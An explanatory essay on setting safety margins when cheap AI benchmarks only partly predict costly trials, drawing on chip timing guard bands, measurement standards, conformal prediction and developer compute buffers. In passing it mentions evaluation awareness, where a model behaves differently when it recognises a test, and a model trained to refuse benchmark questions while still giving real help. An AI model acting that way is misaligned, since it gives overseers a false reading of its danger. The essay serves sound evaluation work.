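# Safety margins for AI deployment when cheap tests only partly predict costly ones

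## What a safety margin is for, with chip design as the first example

A safety margin is the gap between the result at which people act and the result at which they expect harm. Bridge engineers post a weight limit below the load that would damage the bridge, because their estimate of that load could be wrong. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they decide whether to release a model. They need to know how the model would perform in a laboratory trial, under expert review or with real users. They rely largely on automated benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer gives and marks, and benchmark scores predict that performance imperfectly.

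An automated benchmark is a cheap test, meaning a fast, inexpensive evaluation that stands in for a slower or more expensive one. The costly test is the evaluation it replaces, which comes closer to what matters in deployment. Chip designers work with such pairs every day, and they call disagreement between two tests of the same thing "miscorrelation". They also use the term "guard band" for a margin calculated from measurement uncertainty and subtracted from the permitted limit. AI company policies more often use "safety buffer" for the margin they keep.

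### The decision and its two errors

A company's policy might demand stronger safeguards once a model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. That level of ability is called a capability threshold. Finding out directly whether a model has reached it requires a costly test. Researchers would recruit novices, give the model to half of them, and measure the uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. That could take months, while the developer already has the model and its score on a benchmark.

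The developer therefore has to choose a benchmark score at which to act, and can make two kinds of error. In a false clearance, the developer judges the model to be below the threshold when it has in fact reached it, and releases it with weaker safeguards than it needs. In a false alarm, the developer judges the model to have reached the threshold when it is below, and delays a release or turns away legitimate users for no benefit.

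Suppose that models scoring 70% on the benchmark have, on average, just reached the threshold in the trial. A developer who acts only when a model scores at least 70% keeps no margin. If the benchmark's errors are equally likely in either direction, a model exactly at the threshold has an even chance of being wrongly cleared. Acting at 60% leaves a margin of ten points. This catches more of the models whose scores understate their ability, but also more harmless models. With a given pair of tests, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other. How far to move it depends on how much the tests disagree and how bad each kind of error is.

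### Why a cheap and a costly test disagree

Some of the disagreement is noise from asking too few questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 4.9 percentage points, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 10,000 questions, it falls to about 0.5. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions supports a prediction of similar performance on other questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from the set, so the prediction may not carry over to them.

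Systematic bias is error in the same direction each time. A common cause in AI testing is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort, by prompting, tools or further training, to draw out a model's full ability. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A longer version of the original test would have measured the 5% more precisely but would not have revealed this higher ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. Bias can also make a model look more capable than it is, for instance when it has seen the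 benchmark questions in training.

Even a benchmark that is right on average will be wrong about individual models. Two models with the same score may perform quite differently in a laboratory trial, perhaps because one is better at working out why an experiment failed. Residual scatter is the spread of costly-test results around the cheap test's predictions. It averages out over many models, but a developer releasing a single model can't rely on that averaging.

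Finally, the model or its surroundings may change after testing. Developers add tools and further training, and users discover better prompts. Some company policies use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, as a rough measure of how much capability has grown between tests. Even an unchanged model can behave differently after testing if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested.

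Adding questions to the benchmark reduces only the noise. Suppose the residual scatter has a standard deviation of 8 points, and a 100-question benchmark adds noise of 4.9 points. If the two are independent, they combine to √(8² + 4.9²), or about 9.4 points. Lengthening the benchmark to 10,000 questions reduces the total to about 8.0 points, and more questions cannot bring it below 8. A developer can measure a bias on models run on both tests and subtract it, provided the next model has the same bias. To reduce the scatter, the developer needs a cheap test that more closely resembles the costly one. To handle changes after testing, the developer needs to test again or set a margin wide enough to cover them until the next test.

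### Timing slack and the cost of miscorrelation

A digital chip runs to a clock. Between ticks, signals travel through chains of logic gates and wires, and each must reach its endpoint in time. *E2ESlack* (2025) defines slack as the required arrival time minus the actual one. If a signal must arrive within 1,000 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second) and takes 950, the slack is 50 ps. If it takes 1,020, the slack is −20 ps, which is a timing violation. Designers look for violations with static timing analysis, which computes worst-case delays without simulating particular inputs. *Statistical Static Timing Analysis of VLSI as the Statistics of Correlated Extremes* (2024) describes timing verification before fabrication as essential.

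During layout, software places the gates, connects them with wires and keeps adjusting both. These optimisation loops run timing analysis thousands of times, according to *HeteroSTA* (2025), which presents a fast timing tool. The layout software therefore uses a quick built-in version of the analysis. At the end, the team runs a slower "signoff" analysis, which the design has to pass before it goes to the factory.

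In *Machine Learning Applications in Physical Design*, the computer scientist Andrew Kahng (2018) defines miscorrelation as the case in which two tools return different results for the same analysis task, although they apply the same physics to the same input. He regards it as often inevitable when tools must be fast, because better accuracy always takes more computation. Signoff analysis is impractical to run inside the layout loop because the licences cost money, the tools are slow, and teams must repeat the analysis at more than 200 "corners", which are combinations of conditions such as supply voltage, temperature and manufacturing quality.

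Miscorrelation then forces designers to add guard bands, and Kahng describes what happens when these are too small or too large. A false clearance occurs when the layout tool reports positive slack at an endpoint where signoff finds negative slack, and the team has to repair a design it thought was finished. The team can reduce this risk by making the layout tool more pessimistic, but the software will then enlarge gates, shield wires and swap transistor types where nothing was wrong. Those changes use extra area, power and time, and too much pessimism may keep the design from converging at all.

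Kahng writes that timing closure, the work of removing every violation, can take up to 60% of design time, but this figure is one company's estimate, not a survey result. He cites a panel at a 2013 industry conference, and McLellan (2013), in *DAC*, reported on what appears to be the same panel. An executive of the chip designer Arm said there that 60% of Arm's own design process was in the timing closure loop, and that Arm's partners could not devote as much time to it.

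*A Deep Learning Methodology to Proliferate Golden Signoff Timing* (Han, Kahng and colleagues, 2014) shows two leading commercial signoff tools differing by 110 ps on the same path, even though leading chip factories had qualified both. A companion paper, *New Directions for Learning-Based IC Design Tools and Methodologies* (Kahng, 2018), estimates that gaps of over 100 ps could reduce a chip's maximum performance by up to 20%, roughly the gain from a new generation of manufacturing technology. The industry has agreed to act on the signoff result, but the disagreement between the tools means that even this costly test is not the truth, and the manufactured chip may still differ from it.

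Designers keep a separate guard band for variation in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. In *Impact of Guardband Reduction On Design Outcomes*, Jeong, Kahng and Samadi (2009) ran designs through the full layout process with smaller and smaller guard bands. On open-source designs, a 40% cut saved on average 13% of the area, 13% of the power used in switching, 19% of the power lost to leakage and 28% of the turnaround time. They also estimated that the number of working chips per silicon wafer would be highest with an intermediate guard band, rising by up to 4% with a 27% cut but falling after 40%. Smaller chips fit more to a wafer, but presumably the failures that the guard band had prevented eventually outweighed that gain.

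### Graph-based and path-based analysis

Designers can build the margin into the method of analysis instead of adding it afterwards. Kahng, Mallappa and Saul explain the difference between the two main methods in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Path-Based Slack from Graph-Based Timing Analysis* (2018).

A gate usually has several inputs, and signals rise or fall more slowly at some than at others. A slow transition delays the gate's output. Graph-based analysis takes the slowest transition at each gate and passes it on to the next, even if it isn't on the path being checked. The method can therefore overstate a path's delay but not understate it, and the overstatement builds up from gate to gate. Path-based analysis uses only the transitions that occur along each path. Graph-based analysis therefore fails some paths that path-based analysis would pass, but never the reverse.

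Graph-based analysis was too pessimistic by as much as 110 ps on megaboom, a large public processor design with a clock period of 1,200 ps. That is about 9% of the period. Kahng and colleagues point out that the gap does harm even where both methods agree that a path is fast enough, because the layout software does not detect the spare time and so cannot use it to reduce power. Where both methods find a violation, the software repairs more than it needs to.

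Path-based analysis avoids the waste but takes far longer, because the number of paths grows exponentially. In exhaustive mode, a commercial signoff tool ran 15 times slower than graph-based analysis on leon3mp, a processor design with about 108,000 flip-flops (the storage elements where timing paths begin and end), and 150 times slower on megaboom, which has 350,000. A lighter mode recalculates only selected paths and can take as little as twice the time of graph-based analysis, but it may miss the worst path to an endpoint. Teams therefore tend to start with the graph-based method and switch to the path-based one late in the project, at least for the paths that fail. By then, according to the paper, the pessimism has increased the design's area and power use.

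A uniform correction would not help much. On another public design, netcard, Kahng reports gaps between the two methods of zero to 43 ps across 67,423 endpoints. Subtracting 43 ps from every delay would overstate the slack at most endpoints, and would wrongly clear any whose slightly negative slack rose above zero as a result. Leaving the results uncorrected would keep the false alarms. Designers therefore want a prediction of the gap at each path.

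### Learned corrections

Machine learning can make such a prediction if it has enough examples of paths with both results. Han and colleagues ran pairs of timing tools on the same circuits and trained models to estimate one tool's results from the other's. In one comparison, they trained on 17,270 path slacks and tested on 34,066 others. The range of disagreement, from the largest error to the smallest, fell from 139.3 ps to 21.1 ps between two signoff tools, and from 162.8 ps to 23.1 ps between a layout tool and a signoff tool. A guard band that must cover this disagreement can shrink roughly in proportion.

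Kahng and colleagues did the same for graph-based and path-based analysis. Their model breaks a path into overlapping pairs of neighbouring gates, predicts the excess delay in each pair from 13 features of the graph-based report, and adds up the results. In one test on leon3mp, they trained the model on 70% of the paths in a layout and tested it on the rest. In another, they trained it on the design before the software had routed the wires and tested it on the design afterwards, which is closer to how a design team would use the model.

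| Error against path-based analysis, before and after correction | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other paths in the same layout | 10.55 → 2.14 ps | 30.29 → 7.45 ps | 50.78 → 42.70 ps |
| Same design after routing | 9.43 → 6.06 ps | 26.79 → 19.72 ps | 50.78 → 39.46 ps |

The mean error fell by about 80% within one layout but by only 36% after the design moved to the next stage. The largest error barely improved even within one layout, and a guard band meant to cover the worst path depends far more on the largest error than on the mean.

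The correction also loses what made graph-based analysis safe, which is that it errs only toward pessimism. The corrected predictions can err in either direction, and the authors warn that an optimistic one might hide a real violation. In a preliminary comparison on netcard, the version they chose still overstated the slack of some paths by up to 8.21 ps. They accept this because the correction guides the layout software and does not replace signoff.

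Unlike moving the threshold, a better predictor can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. Kahng describes work by Chan and colleagues on predicting where a chip's final wiring will violate the factory's design rules. The usual quick test, a congestion map from a rough first routing, found 24% of the places with violations and wrongly flagged 0.5% of those without. A learned predictor found 74% and wrongly flagged 0.2%.

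Tools that agree well in one setting may not agree in another. Han and colleagues note that discrepancies between timing tools change with new releases, which typically come twice a year. When they applied their correction to a new design with a tighter clock, 407 results fell outside the acceptable range. Retraining on the new data reduced the number to 26.

A more recent example is INSTA, a very fast timing tool from NVIDIA. It copies the delays of individual gates and wires from a signoff tool and recalculates only how they add up. *INSTA* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.999 with signoff on a design with 15 million pins, with a runtime of under a tenth of a second. *HeteroSTA* tested INSTA on eight small designs and also found near-perfect agreement under simple timing constraints. When it added exceptions, such as paths that the analysis should ignore or that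 may take several clock cycles, INSTA's score stayed above 0.92 on seven of the designs but fell to 0.698 on the eighth. HeteroSTA is a competing tool and the exceptions were picked at random, so the lowest figure is probably not typical of industrial work. Still, a user could not have predicted that drop from the 0.999 correlation. A high correlation also doesn't determine how large a guard band should be, because it stays the same if one tool's results are all too high by 50 ps.

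### What chip designers have that AI evaluators usually lack

Chip designers can measure their miscorrelation because they have plenty of data. A single layout has thousands of timing paths, and each yields a pair of results when the team runs both tools. Han and colleagues collected the 10,000 worst paths from each analysis. An AI developer gets only one pair from each model that goes through a costly trial, and may have only a handful of those models. With so few pairs, it is hard to estimate the residual scatter and even harder to estimate the size of the rare large errors.

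A finished chip layout is also fixed, and both tools read the same files. An AI model's test result depends on the prompts, tools and further training that evaluators use, as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% shows. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. They also think the assumptions behind companies' safety buffers are poorly supported, because dangerous abilities need not appear after the warning signs that the buffers rely on.

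Signoff always takes place before manufacture, so when the layout tool wrongly clears a path, signoff finds the violation and the team loses time on a repair. Kahng remarks that poor predictions in this part of chip design probably affect only quality, cost and schedule. The team can therefore reasonably run the early stages with a thin margin, or with a learned correction that is sometimes too optimistic. A developer who releases an AI model on benchmark results alone has no later check like signoff, so if the benchmarks wrongly clear the model, its users will be the ones who find out.

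## How to calculate a guard band from paired test results

Like AI developers, testing laboratories must make pass-or-fail decisions using measurements that could be wrong. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106:2012), written by a joint committee of measurement bodies and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives their method for setting a guard band. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies, explains how to apply it. The method needs only small changes when one test has to predict another, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold in AI testing.

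### The rule for a single measurement

Suppose the law allows a concentration of at most T of mercury in waste water. A laboratory measures a sample and estimates the standard uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of the values that the true concentration might plausibly have. It passes the sample only if the measured value is no higher than an acceptance limit A, which lies below the permitted limit by the guard band w:

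A = T − w, where w = r × U and U = 2u

The multiplier r depends on how much risk of a wrong pass is acceptable. With no guard band (r = 0), a sample measured at exactly T has an even chance of being over the limit, provided the errors follow a normal distribution. With r = 1, the highest value that still passes lies two standard deviations below T, and 2.3% of a normal distribution lies further out than that. Samples with lower measured values carry less risk. ILAC lists these guard bands, rounding some of the risks up:

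| Guard band | Largest chance that a passed item is over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.83 U | 5% |
| U | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 0.16% |
| 3 U | less than one in a million |

For an AI developer, T is the capability threshold, and wrongly passing an item is a false clearance.

Even a narrow guard band can cause good items to be rejected. In an example from OIML, 10 of every 100 resistors that a factory makes fall outside the permitted range. Inspection with a guard band of a quarter of U catches nine of the ten, but it also rejects seven good resistors, almost half of the 16 rejected.

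These figures are averages over the factory's whole output, and the risk in a single case can be much larger. ILAC warns that an instrument accepted under a rule that limits the average risk to 2% can still have a nearly 50% chance of being out of tolerance. A developer deciding about one model needs the risk for that model, given its score.

The margin can also go on the other side of the limit. Police using a radar with an uncertainty of 2% need a reading of about 107 km/h before they can be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. This suits a court, where punishing an innocent driver is the worse error. A developer that strengthens its safeguards only when tests clearly show that a model has crossed the threshold puts the margin on the same side as the police, so it will release most borderline models with weaker safeguards.

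ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. A developer that fixed its margin in advance could not adjust it to suit the score.

### An invented example with twelve models

For an AI developer, u in the formula has to include the error in predicting the costly test's result from the cheap test's, not just the noise in the benchmark score. The developer can estimate that error only from models with results on both tests.

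The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has run both tests on twelve earlier models. Each test is scored from 0 to 100, and the capability threshold is 50 on the costly test. The straight line that best fits the twelve pairs is:

predicted costly score = 5 + 0.6 × cheap score

The residual scatter around this line has a standard deviation of 6. The average cheap score is 50, and the squared distances of the cheap scores from that average add up to 4,000. The line accounts for 0.6² × 4,000 = 1,440 of the variation in the costly scores, and the scatter accounts for 6² × 10 = 360. The line's share is therefore 80%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, and most people would call that strong.

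The line reaches 50 at a cheap score of 75, so a developer with no margin would clear every model that scores below 75. To add a guard band, it calculates a prediction bound, a value that the new model's costly score should stay below with a chosen probability. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of university course material, gives the formula with an upper and a lower bound. Only unexpectedly high ability is dangerous here, so the developer needs just the upper one and can put all of the permitted error on that side:

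upper bound = 5 + 0.6x + t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here x is the new model's score on the cheap test, s is the residual scatter of 6, n is 12, x̄ is the average of 50, and Sxx is the sum of squared deviations from that average, 4,000. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line. The 1/n allows for error in the line's height, and the last term allows for error in its slope, which matters more the further x is from the average.

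The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 2 = 10 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the multiplier from a normal distribution because s is estimated from a small sample. OIML makes the same correction in an example about a banned steroid. A laboratory has estimated its standard deviation from ten samples, so for 95% confidence it multiplies that estimate by 1.83 instead of the normal distribution's 1.64.

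For the twelve models, t is 1.812 at 95% confidence. A score of 56 on the cheap test gives a prediction of 38.6 and a guard band of 1.812 × 6 × 1.045, or about 11.4. The upper bound is then just under 50, so the developer can clear models that score up to 56. At 99% confidence, t is 2.764 and the limit falls to 46, where the prediction is 32.6 and the guard band is 17.3. On the cheap test, the margin is 19 points at 95% confidence and 29 points at 99%, even though the correlation between the two tests is 0.89.

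A margin of this size causes many false alarms. A model that scores 60 on the cheap test is over the 95% limit, although its predicted score on the costly test is 41 and its chance of reaching the threshold of 50 is about 9%. At that score, the developer would hold back roughly ten harmless models for each one that reached the threshold.

The size of the guard band depends mainly on the residual scatter, which can stay the same when the correlation changes. If the twelve cheap test scores had been half as spread out, with the same fitted line and residual scatter, the correlation would have dropped to 0.71, but the 95% limit would still be about 56. To set a margin, a developer needs the residual scatter in points, which a published correlation doesn't give.

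### Setting the confidence level from costs

The choice between 95% and 99% should depend on how bad each error is. Let P be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, given its cheap score. If the developer clears the model, the expected cost is P × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a false clearance. If it holds the model back, the expected cost is (1 − P) × C_alarm, where C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. Clearing is the cheaper choice when the first product is smaller than the second, which gives this rule:

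clear the model only if P < C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer may accept a probability of up to 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The table applies the rule to the invented example.

| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a false clearance | Highest acceptable P | Limit on the cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 75 |
| 1 to 19 | 5% | 56 |
| 1 to 99 | 1% | 46 |
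| 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 30 |

Keeping no margin makes sense only if a false clearance and a false alarm are equally bad. Developers who think a false clearance is worse should keep some margin, and others can use the rule to calculate how much worse a given margin implies it is. In this example, a limit of 70 would imply that a false clearance is only about twice as bad as a false alarm.

It is hard to estimate how much worse a false clearance is than a false alarm. Raising the estimate from 99 to 999 times as bad lowers the limit by 16 points, and few people could say which figure is right for a model that might help someone make a weapon. The rule also treats all false clearances as equally bad, though a model far above the threshold would presumably do more harm than one just over it.

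Existing safety benchmarks provide little of what the calculation needs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. The benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, so a developer would also have to work out the uncertainty.

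### Conformal prediction

The limit of 30 in the last row depends on the far tail of the t-distribution, so it is correct only if the errors around the line are normally distributed. Twelve models are too few to check this. Conformal prediction avoids the assumption because it sets the guard band by counting errors instead of using a multiplier.

The developer fits the line on one group of models and holds out n others that have also taken both tests. For each of the n models, it subtracts the predicted score on the costly test from the actual one. It then adds the largest of these errors to the new model's predicted score. The sum is an upper bound on the new model's actual score, and it fails only if the new model's error is larger than all n earlier ones.

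If the new model is exchangeable with the n earlier ones, meaning that the models could have come in any order without changing the probabilities, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. The chance that it is the largest is then 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. The largest earlier error is therefore a 95% bound if there are at least 19 earlier models, and a 99% bound if there are at least 99. With 199, the developer could use the second-largest error as a 99% bound, so that a single outlier would not determine the margin.

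Twelve models are too few for either level. Even if the developer had a line from elsewhere and used all twelve models for the count, the bound would hold with a probability of only 12/13, or 92%. If it used six to fit the line and six for the count, the probability would be 86%. The 99% limit of 46 in the invented example therefore depends largely on the assumption of a normal distribution.

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average across future models. A 95% bound could hold for nearly every weak model and fail often for the strongest ones, which a developer most needs to judge correctly.

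Researchers who predict one benchmark from another have far more data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model largely determine all its scores. Their tool, BenchPress, predicts missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points and gives conformal 90% intervals. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs only the correlations between benchmarks, estimated on earlier models. One of the paper's datasets covers 5,452 language models.

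A median error of 4.6 points means half of the predictions are off by more than that. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 6.8 points, and a one-sided 95% guard band would be about 11 points wide, similar to the one in the invented example. That band would apply to predicting one published benchmark score from others. A laboratory trial differs more from a benchmark than most benchmarks differ from each other, so predicting its result would probably require a wider band.

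### Few models, and models that are related

Studies that compare AI tests often have even fewer pairs than the invented example. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research the inner workings of language models, reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between its scores and a general index of model ability. The paper describes this as strong, but it comes from four models, and four models in random order would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports a perfect rank correlation across three models between its planning score and TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. Three models in random order would also match perfectly one time in six.

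Suppose the developer in the example had only four models, with the same fitted line, scatter and spread of cheap scores. The 95% limit would fall from 56 to about 42. At 99%, t rises to 6.97 with two degrees of freedom, which keeps the upper bound above 50 at every cheap score, so the developer could not clear any model without running the costly test.

Twelve models also leave a lot of uncertainty about the scatter, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.2 to 10.5. If the true scatter were 10.5, a model at the 95% limit would have about a 14% chance of reaching the threshold, not 5%. The t multiplier makes the bound right on average over many sets of twelve models, but the developer has only one set and can't tell whether it is representative. Collecting more pairs would reduce the uncertainty. Software teams can also use a few costly test scores to correct many cheap ones.

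The formula also treats each model as independent evidence. But a developer's earlier models may share training data and methods, and if one does better in the laboratory than its benchmark score predicts, similar models probably will too. If the twelve models provided only as much information as six independent ones, the limits would be about 52 at 95% and 32 at 99%.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked how much this matters. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on well-known common-sense benchmarks. They also ran them on eight tasks that should require the same abilities in a richer context, such as working out what someone falsely believes. Some of the simple correlations looked excellent. The rank correlation between the WinoGrande benchmark and the false-belief task was 0.88, close to the figure in the invented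 example.

When Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for the models' size, their family and their scores on benchmarks unrelated to common sense, no correlation remained statistically significant. The links may still exist because, as they acknowledge, 23 models are few for so many adjustments. In a second check, closer to what a developer would do, they fitted a formula to five families, used it to predict the sixth, and repeated this for each family. With commonsense scores added to model size and the other benchmarks, the best formula explained 48% of the variation on the false-belief task and 45% on TRIP, a task about following physical events in a story. On two other tasks, one of them about sarcasm, the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

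Benchmarks that explain 48% of the variation leave a scatter of √(1 − 0.48), or 72%, of the original spread. A guard band based on them would therefore be only 28% narrower than one based on no cheap test, and this was the best result among the eight tasks. The tasks are multiple-choice questions and the models have at most 72 billion parameters, so the study can't show how well benchmarks predict what the largest models do in real use. A developer with models from several families could still use the study's method by leaving out one family at a time and using the errors on that family as its estimate of s.

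The evidence is mixed for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding had weak and mostly negative correlations with scores on agent tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a strong correlation between a mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on real software repairs. The two studies used different sets of models, and a set of models with similar abilities will show a weak correlation even if the tests are closely related.

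### Thresholds above the strongest model tested

In the invented example, the limits of 46 and 56 are close to the average score, where the line is most reliable. For dangerous capabilities, it's more likely that no earlier model has reached the threshold, so the developer has to extend the line beyond its data.

Suppose the twelve cheap scores are spread evenly from 21 to 79, and the threshold on the costly test is 70 instead of 50. The line reaches 70 at a cheap score of 108, but the cheap test's maximum is 100, so without a margin the developer would clear every model. The 95% guard band lowers the limit to 87, which is still above the highest earlier score of 79. The developer would clear models scoring between 79 and 87 by assuming that the line stays straight beyond its data. The prediction formula doesn't allow for the line bending. Its last term grows with distance from the average,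 but it covers only error in the slope of a straight line. A cautious developer could require the costly test before clearing any model that scores higher than every model in its data.

Research on scaling laws, formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size or training computation, shows how errors grow beyond the range of the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent estimates of one such law, each based on 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agree well near the data, and the laws extrapolate successfully to models about ten times larger. For still larger models, they diverge because each depends increasingly on its own estimate of the error that would remain however large the model became. The small runs contain little information about this remaining error.

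The choice of curve matters too. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits several formulas to benchmark results up to a cutoff in training compute, then checks their predictions above it. A simple power law had a low average error wherever the cutoff was set. Two-stage formulas had larger errors, which varied more with the cutoff. Someone with a single dataset would not know in advance which kind of formula to trust.

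The right curve may not be straight, or even always rise. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that performance on real tasks is at best roughly linear in some transformation of a model's training error, and sometimes gets worse as models grow. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that simple laws often work in controlled experiments, but predictions of performance on real tasks have been much noisier than predictions of training error.

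Suppose that, for the developer in the example, laboratory performance hardly changes until models reach a certain level on the benchmark and then rises steeply. A straight line fitted to all the points will be too high in the middle and too low at the top, so the developer will wrongly clear strong models. With twelve points, it may not notice the curve.

Scores on benchmarks with a fixed maximum bunch together near the top. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore convert each percentage p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 50% to 60% increases the logit by 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% increases it by 2.5. The conversion can't separate models that answer every question correctly, because they all have the same score however much their laboratory results differ.

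Developers can test for some of these problems by predicting newer models' scores from those of older models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models, using only the scores of models released earlier and a few scores of the new one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement is automatic, because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. Still, the test is more realistic than hiding scores at random, because new models are usually stronger than earlier ones, while conformal prediction relies on them being exchangeable. A developer that finds larger errors on newer models should base its guard band on those errors.

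### Noise and bias in the two tests

Noise in the cheap test makes the fitted line too flat. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the cheap scores is about 19 points. If each score comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of 4.9, noise accounts for about 7% of the variance, and removing it would raise the slope from 0.6 to 0.64. This does no harm as long as the developer gives the new model the same 100 questions, because the new score is then equally noisy. If the developer switches to a much longer version of the benchmark, the line will underestimate the strongest models. The error is only about one point for a model that scores 75, but it grows when the earlier models are more alike. If the standard deviation were half as large, the corrected slope would be 0.82 and the error would be more than five points.

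Noise in the costly test, by contrast, makes the guard band wider than it needs to be. Suppose each laboratory trial has a standard error of 4 points. Then only √(6² − 4²), or about 4.5 points, of the residual scatter of 6 comes from real differences between models. The developer wants to know the model's true ability, not the result of another noisy trial, so it could narrow the guard band by about a quarter. Noise may also explain some of the poor predictions that Gevers and Daelemans found. One task on which the formulas failed had only 31 questions, which gives a standard error of 9 points at a score of 50%.

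A guard band does not cover bias. OIML assumes the laboratory has already corrected its measurement for every significant systematic error it knows about. AI developers often can't do this, because weak elicitation may have lowered the costly test's results by an unknown amount. If better prompts and tools would add 10 points to every model's result in the laboratory trial, the 95% limit in the example should be 39 instead of 56. The twelve pairs would not reveal this bias, because it shifts every result equally and leaves the residual scatter at 6.

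Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators could partly make up for this by using advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. The results of the costly tests would then be closer to the most an attacker could achieve. They add that this holds only if nobody steals the model, because a thief would have the same advantages.

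The costly test may be only a substitute for measuring the harm that matters. Yu and colleagues give the example of toxic language, where halving a model's score on a benchmark doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does. In that case the developer's line predicts the costly test well, but the threshold is in the wrong place.

### Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

Medical researchers often replace a slow outcome, such as survival, with a quick measurement, such as tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint. In 2006 the statisticians Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed a margin for this, the surrogate threshold effect. They fit a line through past trials, using each trial's effect on the surrogate and effect on the real outcome as one point. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate at which the prediction bound for the real outcome still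 shows some benefit, and it is calculated in the same way as the limit of 56 in the invented example. This margin protects patients only if the new drug acts through the same mechanisms as the earlier ones. Otherwise a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients, as happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. CAST took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and gave them either a drug or a placebo. Among those given encainide or flecainide, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The extra beats had predicted deaths well enough among untreated patients, but reducing them with these drugs did not prevent deaths. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a model to refuse a benchmark's dangerous questions.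 The score would fall, but the model might still give a determined user as much help in the laboratory as before.

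## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: buffers measured in compute and time

A guard band calculated from paired tests covers errors in predicting one test's result from the other's, but not changes made after testing, such as new tools, further training and better prompts.

A developer can test the exact model it plans to release, or it can test an earlier version and require a result low enough that the later one is unlikely to have reached the capability threshold. Testing the release model involves less guesswork, but the release has to wait for the tests, and a company in a hurry may do them badly. Testing an earlier version lets training continue during the tests, but the developer needs a buffer for everything that changes between the two versions.

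A developer that tests the final model still needs some buffer, because the model can become more capable after the test. Customers can attach new tools to it after its release, and a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could train it further. Both plans need an allowance for these later gains, and the second also needs one for growth between the test and the release.

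Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, both adopted the second plan in their first safety policies and specified a numerical buffer. Neither company's current policy specifies one.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) described its buffer in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. The company promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the security measures protecting it. To do this, it had to notice an approaching threshold during training. It risked overshooting the threshold because thorough tests take a long time and a half-trained model may perform worse than the finished one.

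Anthropic therefore planned to use warning tests that a model would pass before it became dangerous. It measured the gap between passing the tests and becoming dangerous in effective compute, which it planned to track through measures of general ability, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

The policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning (further training after the main run). It called for a sixfold buffer, so a model should trigger the warning tests at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

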